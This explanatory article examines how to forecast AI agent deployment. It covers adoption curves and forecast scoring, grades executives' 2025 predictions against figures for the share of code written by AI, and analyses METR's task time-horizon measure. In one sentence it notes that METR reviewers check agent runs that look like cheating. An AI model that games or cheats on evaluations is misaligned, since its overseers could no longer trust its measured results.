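# Forecasting the deployment of AI agents: capability milestones and observed adoption

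## What a forecast of agent deployment predicts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting on its environment with limited human direction. Developers sell agents that write software, answer customers, search the web and handle office paperwork, and employers, investors and governments want to know how widely these agents will be used in two or five years. Some forecasters predict when AI will reach a milestone, such as being able to take over the whole of a programmer's job. Others use surveys, usage logs and revenue to estimate how fast adoption is changing. The two approaches often give different answers, and it is unclear how much weight a predicted milestone date should get relative to measured use. Part of the disagreement arises because forecasts that look alike are about different events.

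### Agents, chatbots and fixed automation

Suppose a supplier bills a company €12,400 for 62 crates of parts, at €200 a crate, but the company's warehouse recorded only 60. Someone has to settle the €400 difference.

A clerk pastes an invoice and a delivery note into a chatbot and asks what is wrong. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The chatbot finds the discrepancy and drafts a letter. The clerk sends the letter, waits for the reply, checks the warehouse records and makes the payment.

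Fixed automation handles the routine part of the clerk's work by following steps that a programmer wrote in advance. Accounting software compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, holds any payment where they differ by more than €100, and sends the supplier a standard e-mail. If the supplier replies that the last two crates came on a second lorry, the software has no step for handling that reply, so the case goes to the clerk.

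An agent is asked to settle a dispute with a supplier and given access to the mailbox, the warehouse log and the payment system. It reads the supplier's answer, looks for a second delivery, finds two crates logged three days later under the wrong order number, corrects the entry and pays the full amount. If it had found nothing, it would have asked for a credit note. Nobody set the order of these steps in advance, and each depended on the result of the one before. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a workflow or a single prompt by its repeated loop of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome.

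Not everyone uses the word this way. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition in the research literature, and companies differ too. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, is stricter and requires memory that lasts between interactions, plans of several steps, use of outside tools, and freedom to act without approval at every step. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* notes that some customers also say "agent" when a language model follows a path that a programmer has fixed, which Anthropic calls a workflow. The accounting software above would become a workflow if its owner added a language model to read the suppliers' e-mails.

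A company with such a workflow can truthfully tell a survey that it uses AI agents, even though it has none under Anthropic's definition. Two surveys of the same companies in the same month could therefore report very different shares of companies using agents if they define the term differently.

### From capability to unchecked use

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND, drafted by language models and checked by the researchers. It separates three events that forecasters conflate: a capability exists somewhere, people build it into products and routines, and society changes measurably as a result. With agents, most of the confusion is about the second event, which involves several steps. Even if a model can settle invoice disputes in a test, its developer still has to release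 it, giving outsiders full or restricted access. Organisations then have to adopt it and decide on its delegated autonomy, meaning how much they let it do without a person checking each step.

Suppose a forecaster wrote in 2025 that AI would settle nine out of ten invoice disputes by the end of 2027, and in 2027 a model does so in a trial. The forecast was right about capability. But the developer may worry that a model this capable with payment systems is also good at fraud, and offer it only to a few banks. Or it may release the model to everyone and find that most companies don't connect it, because their order and delivery records are in incompatible systems. Or the companies may connect it, but every finance director may require a clerk to approve each payment. A survey would count those companies as adopters, but a plan that assumed the clerks would leave would be wrong.

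Few people who hear a forecast of "90% by 2027" for a capability realize how much lower the chance of its unsupervised use can be. Suppose the forecaster gives a 90% chance that the capability arrives in time, an 80% chance of general release if it does, a 50% chance that a given company adopts the released system, and a 30% chance that the company then drops the checks. The chance that an agent settles that company's invoices alone is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

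The stages also don't always come in order. A company may let a mediocre agent handle disputes below €50 unchecked because mistakes there cost little. A sceptic who correctly judges the models unreliable may therefore be wrong to predict that nobody will use them. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The finance director's rule makes the clerk an approver. Lifting the rule would make the clerk an observer, even though the model and its work would stay the same.

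Usage records give some support to the separation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. New users switched to automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the difference a deployment overhang. The smooth growth suggests that something besides capability contributed, such as users' growing trust. The size of the overhang is unclear, since the data cover one provider and the length of a stretch also depends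 on how fast the model works.

Capability probably helps adoption, but the data in *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) do not establish how much. *AgentPulse* scored 50 agents and found almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement) between results on standard tests and signs of adoption such as downloads. However, its scoring rules alone could hide a real relationship. Agents without published test results received a neutral score of 0.5, and agents without public code or a marketplace listing received zero for adoption however many customers they had. Among the 35 agents with public code, a score that combined test results with the tone of online discussion had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of programmers who had bookmarked the agent's code.

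### The frontier capability race

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier capability race is the competition among AI developers, and among states, to build the most capable one first. Sarma and colleagues recount that between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model, and each briefly led the tests before the next overtook it. By then, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. That spending does not necessarily show that they believe the goal is near, because a company may invest out of fear that a rival will reach it first.

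The race can shape deployment by producing better models. A finance department has little use for an agent that loses track of a dispute after the third e-mail, but the agent's successor may be able to keep track. Most milestone forecasts are about this kind of improvement.

The race can also change when developers release a model, and to whom. A developer that expects a rival to launch next month has a reason to release early and widely. If its model has dangerous skills, or skills that a government regards as a strategic asset, it has a reason to limit access to selected customers or keep the model in-house, where it can go on using it for its own work. The race can therefore lead to a better best model that fewer outsiders are allowed to use. A forecaster who infers deployment only from the best model's progress will miss this.

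### How forecasters arrive at a number

Trend extrapolation projects a quantity's regular past trend into the future. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation developers use to train frontier models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, similarly tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete. Small differences in the growth rate compound, so over five years fourfold annual growth multiplies a quantity by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by nearly 7,800. The method assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue. Forecasters also need a way to convert the extrapolated quantity into the one the forecast's user cares about, and there is no law for converting training computation into, for example, the number of invoices agents settle.

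A base rate is the frequency or speed with which something happened in comparable past cases. Choosing those cases is difficult. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The first figure measures economic effect and the second measures people trying a product, so they are precedents for different stages of agent deployment.

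Expert elicitation means asking experts for forecasts through surveys or structured panels. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and an even chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116. One year earlier, those dates were 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the extra requirement of economic deployment in one place and to question wording in another, and the medians alone don't show which of these respondents had in mind. AI researchers also have no particular training in forecasting. Some panels therefore add superforecasters, who were selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments but usually know less about AI. No track record yet shows which group's judgement deserves more weight on long-range questions.

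A scenario describes one possible sequence of events and their causes. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed example in which AI companies come to automate their own research. Writing a scenario helps expose missing steps. For example, a writer who predicts that a capable model will lead to a finance department without clerks must explain how the auditors responded. But each added detail makes a scenario less probable, though more vivid. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another has occurred.

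### The shape of adoption

Trend lines for adoption need a correction, since no share of companies can pass 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, keep "adoption" for the decision of one person, team or firm and "diffusion" for the social process by which the level of adoption rises (a process they expect to be slow for AI). Forecasters commonly describe diffusion with the logistic curve:

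share(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

K is the ceiling at which the share levels off. It might be 80% of large companies, if the other 20% have too few disputes to make adoption worthwhile. The midpoint t0 is the date when the share reaches half of K and grows fastest. The rate r sets the steepness of the curve. The share takes about 4.4/r years to climb from 10% to 90% of K, or about 4.4 years if r is 1 per year. Well before the midpoint, the curve looks like exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69/r years.

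That resemblance causes trouble. Take two invented futures for the invoice agent, both with r = 1:

| Year | Ceiling 80%, midpoint 2028 | Ceiling 40%, midpoint early 2027 (2027.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 2025 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 2026 | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| 2028 | 40.0% | 27.6% |
| 2030 | 70.5% | 37.7% |

No ordinary business survey could distinguish the two curves in 2026, but by 2030 one share is nearly double the other. Early measurements of use give a fair idea of the present level and the growth rate, r, but hardly any idea of the ceiling, K. A capability milestone could improve the forecast here, because a model that handles cases its predecessors could not may raise the ceiling or bring the midpoint forward. It may also do neither, if the developer restricts access or companies keep their rules. A forecaster who relies on the milestone should state which parameter it changes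 and by how much.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A survey's median is the middle respondent's answer. Neither means much without an interval. A forecaster with a median of 2029 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2035 gives a 10% chance to an earlier date and 10% to a later date or never, so the forecast isn't refuted if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2030. Over many such forecasts, about 80% of the intervals should contain the outcome.

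A forecast can be scored only if it has a resolution criterion, a stated rule for deciding whether it came true. "Agents will be common in finance departments by 2027" has none. A usable version would name a survey, a date, a minimum company size and a threshold, such as at least 25% of respondents reporting that an AI agent sends payments without prior human approval. The choice of criterion can also affect the predicted date. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans across most kinds of work) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that the site's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions. A narrower target is easier to reach, which probably makes these dates earlier than those from surveys that use a broader one.

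The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 70% to the payments question scores (0.7 - 1)² = 0.09 if it comes true and (0.7 - 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected score for stating p is q(1 - p)² + (1 - q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

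A single score shows little about a forecaster's accuracy, since a careful forecaster will sometimes give 70% to things that don't happen. Accuracy has to be judged by the average score over many resolved questions, and no forecasts of the arrival of artificial general intelligence have resolved. Forecasts about agents at work are easier to score because many of them named 2025 or 2026.

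## Company leaders' predictions that 2025 would be the year of agents

Executives whose companies were building agents made some of the most widely quoted forecasts for 2025. Between January and March 2025, two executives at OpenAI and one at Anthropic predicted that agents would soon work inside companies, run errands for consumers and write most software, and the deadlines for all three predictions have passed.

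### What the executives said

In *Reflections*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that these agents might "materially change the output of companies". Employees work for hours without a manager approving each step, so joining the workforce implies that companies would both adopt agents and let them work with similar autonomy. Materially changing output adds an economic effect. Altman did not quantify any of these predictions. One fair test would be whether, by the end of 2025, several companies outside the AI industry could trace a measurable change in their output to agents.

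The word "may" makes Altman's forecast hard to grade. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025), which dates the post to 6 January, reported it as a prediction that agents "will" join the workforce. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 40% would get a Brier score of 0.16, while a forecast of certainty would get 1, the worst possible score.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, made a similar prediction about consumer tasks at Davos on 21 January. According to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), he expected the year to bring "ChatGPT doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out forms or getting a restaurant reservation. "We're going to be able to do that, no question," he added. Weil was forecasting capability and release, and did not predict how many people would use such a product. His forecast would have succeeded if, by December,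 OpenAI had offered a product that finished these chores without the user having to take over.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prediction about programming on 10 March, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought that in three to six months, between June and September 2025, the world would be "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. This was a forecast of adoption, since AI writes a company's code only if the company's programmers use it. In the same answer he said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, settle its overall design and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to take over these "little islands" eventually but gave no date.

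He also didn't say whose code he meant. The Information revisited the prediction after the six months were up and took it to cover all code. A more charitable reading limits it to Anthropic's code.

### How much code AI writes

Google and Anthropic have both published figures for the share of their own code written by AI. Fortune (2024) reported Google's first figure, from an earnings call. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the figure for spring 2025, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the later ones. Anthropic's figures are in its June 2026 publication *When AI builds itself*.

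| Date | Company | Share of code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | over 25% of new code |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | low single digits, merged code |
| April 2025 | Google | about 30% of new code |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% of new code |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% of new code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | over 80% of merged code |

("Merged" code is code that programmers have accepted into the company's shared codebase.)

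When the window for Amodei's 90% prediction closed in September 2025, Google was at roughly half. Eight months later, Anthropic reported "more than 80%". It would presumably have reported 90% if it had reached that level, so even on the charitable reading the prediction was probably at least eight months late.

A logistic curve gives a rough date for AI's share of Google's code to reach 90%. On such a curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds (the AI share divided by the human share) grow by a constant factor in equal stretches of time. Google's odds were 1 to 3 at a 25% share, 1 to 1 at 50% and 3 to 1 at 75%, so they tripled in about twelve months and again in about six. One more tripling would bring them to 9 to 1, or a 90% share, around October 2026 at the recent pace or January 2027 at the average pace. That would be 19 to 22 months after Amodei's prediction, instead of the three to six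 he gave. It would take longer if AI never writes some of Google's code, because the ceiling would then be below 100%.

The day after Amodei spoke, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said he expected the figure to be "more like 20-30%", as Fortune (2025) reported. For Google's code in autumn 2025, Krishna's estimate was at least 20 points too low and Amodei's was 40 points too high. By the following April, Amodei's estimate was much closer than Krishna's.

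### Why these figures don't settle the claim

The companies appear to count different things. In the winter of 2024–25, Google reported that AI wrote over 25% of its code, while Anthropic's share was in the low single digits. Google's programmers are unlikely to have relied on AI many times more heavily than Anthropic's. More likely, Google's figure included short completions that programmers accept while typing, while Anthropic's counted code written by its model, Claude. A forecast that AI will write "90% of the code" can therefore come true at different dates under the two counting methods.

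AI also increases the total amount of code, because it makes it easy to produce tests, one-off scripts and internal tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. If a programmer still writes 1,000 lines a month and an agent adds 9,000 lines of tests, AI writes 90% of the new code without replacing any of the programmer's own work.

Even if Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers may not be writing less than they did before. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote a share s of that code, the rest came to 8 × (1 − s) times the old daily output. At 80%, that is 1.6 times the old output, and it falls below the old output only when s exceeds 87.5%. This estimate is rough, because the eightfold rise describes a typical engineer and the 80% describes the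 whole codebase. Some of Anthropic's staff say they have stopped writing code altogether. Anthropic also concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity.

AI companies are unusual employers of programmers. Their staff know the tools well, and their managers want them to use the product. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, before outsiders could. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, and an OpenAI researcher who posts as "Roon" have largely stopped writing code by hand. A bank that has a payment system from the 1980s and answers to a regulator is in a different position. Even at technology firms, management partly decides how much code is written with AI. Meta's internal targets for 2026 include having 65% of its engineers use AI for more than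 three quarters of the code they commit.

In October 2025, Amodei blurred the difference between Anthropic and other companies by saying the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" before narrowing the claim to many teams at Anthropic. Many news reports repeated only the first part.

This evidence also gives little support to Altman's claim. Agents had advanced furthest in programming, yet when Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers in 2025, most said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work. They used agents for much of the day but still checked almost everything. Altman was right on the weakest reading of his claim, since agents did begin to change the output of a few software companies in 2025, but companies in general had not taken on agents as anything like staff.

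### Agents that browse and buy

Two days after Weil spoke, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser, as a "research preview". Axios' *AI+* (2025) found that the demonstrations offered only slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries. Weil's prediction was right as a forecast of release, and he must have known that it would be.

The search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025, and OpenAI followed with its own, Atlas, in October, but reliability lagged behind. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes ChatGPT Agent, a successor to Operator, spending fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. This single anecdote doesn't establish a failure rate, but drop-down menus are common in online forms, and forms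 were one of Weil's two examples.

Shopping is a better test because it is clear whether someone bought something. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which lets people buy a product without leaving ChatGPT, and Walmart joined the following month. Walmart said in March 2026 that shoppers who could buy inside the chat bought at about a third of the rate of shoppers whom ChatGPT sent to Walmart's own site. OpenAI then began returning checkout to retailers. The two groups were looking at different products, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but a threefold gap is large.

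People were still interested in shopping with AI. Adobe Analytics, which tracks visits to American retail sites, found that traffic from AI services rose 393% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Those visits were also about 42% more likely to end in a purchase than visits from other channels, whereas a year earlier they had been about 38% less likely. Like the clerk in the invoice example, American shoppers were evidently happy to let a chatbot help but kept the payment step for themselves.

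Adoption may have been faster in China. The payment company Alipay announced in 2026 that its service for purchases through AI had handled more than 120 million transactions in one week. Users of Alibaba's Qwen chatbot can order food and drinks inside the app. The count is Alipay's own and doesn't show how often an agent chose and paid without the buyer confirming the order. Still, the volume suggests that the poor result at Walmart reflected the product and its market as well as the state of the models.

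OpenAI has since renewed its consumer forecast. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told Axios that within a year people would have proactive assistants "constantly running in the background" and would trust them to make decisions. Her forecast is harder to meet than Weil's because it requires that trust, which American shoppers had so far withheld.

### A miss, or slightly early

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard from the AI Forecast Ledger, gives each prediction a target date and a rule for success. Its 4 September 2026 issue marked both Altman's and Amodei's predictions as missed. Of the eleven forecasts it followed, five had settled and one of those had come true, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site's editors pick the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often company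 leaders are right.

In October, Benjamin Todd (2026) reached a much more positive verdict in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, including expert panels, had expected too little. Company leaders were the main exception, and he judged them only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that anyone who assumed leaders' six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

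The two verdicts are compatible, because the Ledger grades whether an event met its deadline, while Todd considers how far off the predicted date was. Suppose AI first writes 90% of Google's code in January 2027. Amodei, who said September 2025 at the latest, would have missed by sixteen months. Someone who expected the same event in 2040 and predicted it "by 2040" would be off by about thirteen years, but a deadline-based grader would count the prediction as correct. Todd also compares leaders with other forecasters, most of whom expected slower progress than occurred, whereas the Ledger compares each claim only with the outcome.

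Which grade matters depends on the decision. An employer who stopped hiring programmers for autumn 2025 because of Amodei's remark needed its deadline to be accurate. A student choosing a degree that spring would have been better served by Amodei's number than by Krishna's, even with the delay. *Claim Chowder* (2026), from the blog Daring Fireball, shows how a reader can move from one grade to the other. The blogger had put Amodei's prediction in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. When the day came, he decided that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly been too facile.

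Todd's rule can't fully account for unfulfilled predictions, because a delay can be measured only once the event has happened. These predictions either drop out of the average or enter it with a delay that is still growing. Altman's prediction, read strictly, is one of them. Todd agrees that AI had produced no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026. The rule therefore describes leaders' forecasts of capability better than their forecasts of what other organisations will do.

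### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later left it, disagreed with calling 2025 the year of agents. In a late 2025 interview quoted by Newport, he said there had been "overpredictions going on in the industry" and that "the Decade of the Agent" was a better description. He compared agents to an employee or an intern and argued that they fell short because, among other things, they could not operate a computer reliably and did not retain what they were taught. He had recently written a small language-model project using only autocomplete, although he used AI heavily for routine web applications.

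Whether Karpathy or the executives prove right depends mostly on how far the success of coding agents carries over to other work. Aaron Levie, who heads the software company Box, told Axios that coding has "the perfect workflow" for AI because it is text-based and modular and gives quick feedback, while other office work is "10 times messier". Newport observes that no equivalent of Claude Code appeared for other jobs in 2025. However, the AI-generated share of Google's code rose from half to three quarters in roughly the six months around and after Karpathy's interview, which is fast if the technology still has a decade of basic problems to solve. That rise is in reviewed code and is not evidence that agents have learned to work like employees, so Karpathy's forecast remains untested and, like Altman's, has no resolution criterion.

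### Forecasters who sell the product

Altman, Weil and Amodei all had commercial reasons to say that useful agents were close, because such expectations attract customers, investors and engineers. Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic published its 80% figure while preparing to go public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. In the same post, Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause in AI development. That fits poorly with a commercial motive, although warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

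Company leaders also see results before outsiders do. Weil knew about Operator, and Amodei introduced his 90% prediction with "what we are finding", two weeks after his company had released the first version of Claude Code. Outsiders cannot tell from the words alone whether an executive is reporting private evidence or trying to attract business. Track records help somewhat. On coding, Amodei's prediction came true about a year late, and Krishna's skeptical forecast was further from Google's eventual result.

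Company leaders know what their next model can do and decide when to release it. They can also tell their own engineers to use it, so the man who forecast the share of AI-written code at Anthropic had partial control over the result. They have no comparable knowledge of whether a finance director at another company will let an agent act without a clerk's approval. Their predicted dates therefore deserve the most weight for capability and release, less for adoption by others, and the least for delegated autonomy.

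In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error of that size is small for a ten-year forecast but longer than the entire period of a six-month one. He has continued to make short-term forecasts. In January 2026, according to Fortune, he told an audience at Davos that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That would include the design decisions he had said ten months earlier that people would still make. His forecast runs to January 2027 at the latest, or to January 2029 under Todd's rule.

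## METR's time horizon and what it says about usable agents

Leaders of AI companies can base forecasts on models that outsiders haven't seen. Other forecasters rely on public tests, and many start from a chart by METR that shows how long a task the best models can complete. METR measures each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This horizon rose from a few seconds for 2019 models to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

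*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### From timed tasks to a trend

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people on two existing collections of software and research problems, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 new short tasks. METR's testers are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long.

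Each agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and human reviewers check runs that look like cheating. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, T50 is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

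The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228. The new tasks raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to 214 minutes, and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, recent progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023.

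In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. This has little effect on long-range forecasts, because even at the slower doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals only about six weeks of progress.

### When a model would reach a month of work

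A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes log2(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. The date depends on which doubling time the forecaster chooses:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | A 167-hour horizon arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | late February 2028 |

A doubling time of 207 days, a little closer to the original seven months, puts the month-long horizon in spring 2028. The original work's long-run extrapolation had put it in 2030, and one of the main contributors to that work, writing for METR (2026) in January, still defended the extrapolation. Most of the difference comes from the starting point, because Opus 4.6 scored well above the old trend line.

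That starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days, a true value of 66 hours would have put the month-long horizon in June 2026, while 5 hours would put it in May 2027. David Rein, who works at METR, has also warned that the estimate is very noisy.

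The speed of progress is better established than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times and for people who failed a task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 without changing the slope of the trend. However, the slope could be wrong if METR happened to use stronger testers on harder tasks, and the public data can't rule that out.

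Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve. Tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in 2024, when models were crossing the range from 3 to 30 minutes, may therefore have required little improvement in the models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours a year later, the horizon doubled about every 100 days. This later growth is better evidence of improvement, because Fithian found the ordinary logarithmic scale roughly right for tasks of that length.

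The evidence is mixed on whether the fast trend will last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online essay, attributes the trend to reinforcement learning, in which developers train models by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but the essay predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once the training takes up a sizable share. However, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

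So far, underestimating progress has been the bigger mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR employee, describes a forecast made when Opus 4.5 held the record. The median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours soon afterwards, and in May METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, already above the low end of the forecast with over seven months left.

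### From half the time to nearly always

Marcus's main objection to METR's time horizon chart, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is that a 50% success bar does not address reliable performance "at all". For example, a finance director has little use for an agent that pays the right amount half the time, unless a clerk checks every payment. The horizons at 80% success grow at a similar pace but are much shorter.

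The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model that converts one success rate into another. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of getting through then halves with every additional T50:

p(t) = 2^(-t/T50)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = 0.32 × T50. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the 80% horizon should then have been 93 minutes. METR's curve put it at 27. The table shows how far the constant-risk model and METR's curve diverge for that model:

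| Success rate required | Longest task under constant risk | Longest task on METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 98% | 8 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The last rows shouldn't be treated as measurements. METR's contributor explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

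The 27-minute estimate should also be treated with caution, because METR's curve has only two parameters and results on long tasks therefore affect the estimate for short ones. If a model begins to solve a few very long tasks, its curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even if the model has not become worse at any task. The gap between 93 and 27 minutes is therefore weaker evidence against constant risk than it appears.

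Still, the real curve is probably flatter than Ord's, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that always fails more than 1% of short tasks can't reach 99% on short tasks overall, however small its risk per minute on the others.

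This is partly good news for companies. Suppose an agent settles 80% of invoice disputes correctly. If every dispute carried the same 20% risk of error, a company would have to check them all. But the agent might get 99% right in the three quarters of disputes that involve a miscount and only 23% right in the quarter that involve a second delivery, which still averages 80%. A company that can tell the two kinds apart in advance could let the agent settle the miscounts alone and send the rest to a clerk. It can't tell from the headline horizon whether such sorting is possible.

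A company that can't sort its tasks and needs 99% reliability on work that takes a person an hour would need a model with a 50% horizon of 69 hours, if the risk of failure is constant throughout a task. If later models' success curves are as flat as METR's for Opus 4.5, it would need a horizon of nearly 2,600 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6, models would reach the 69-hour horizon in September 2026 at the fastest doubling time and in June 2027 at the slowest. They would reach the longer horizon between December 2027 and April 2030. These dates are for tasks like METR's, and they depend on the shape of the curve at least as much as on the doubling time, which forecasters usually argue about.

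METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If that is right, companies with strict reliability requirements will get usable agents some years later than the headline 50% horizon suggests. Nobody has the data to test this assumption at 99% reliability.

### Where the measure runs out

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Long tasks have always been scarce. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original set took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, to 31. METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the rest. If the estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could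 be misjudging how much progress accelerated.

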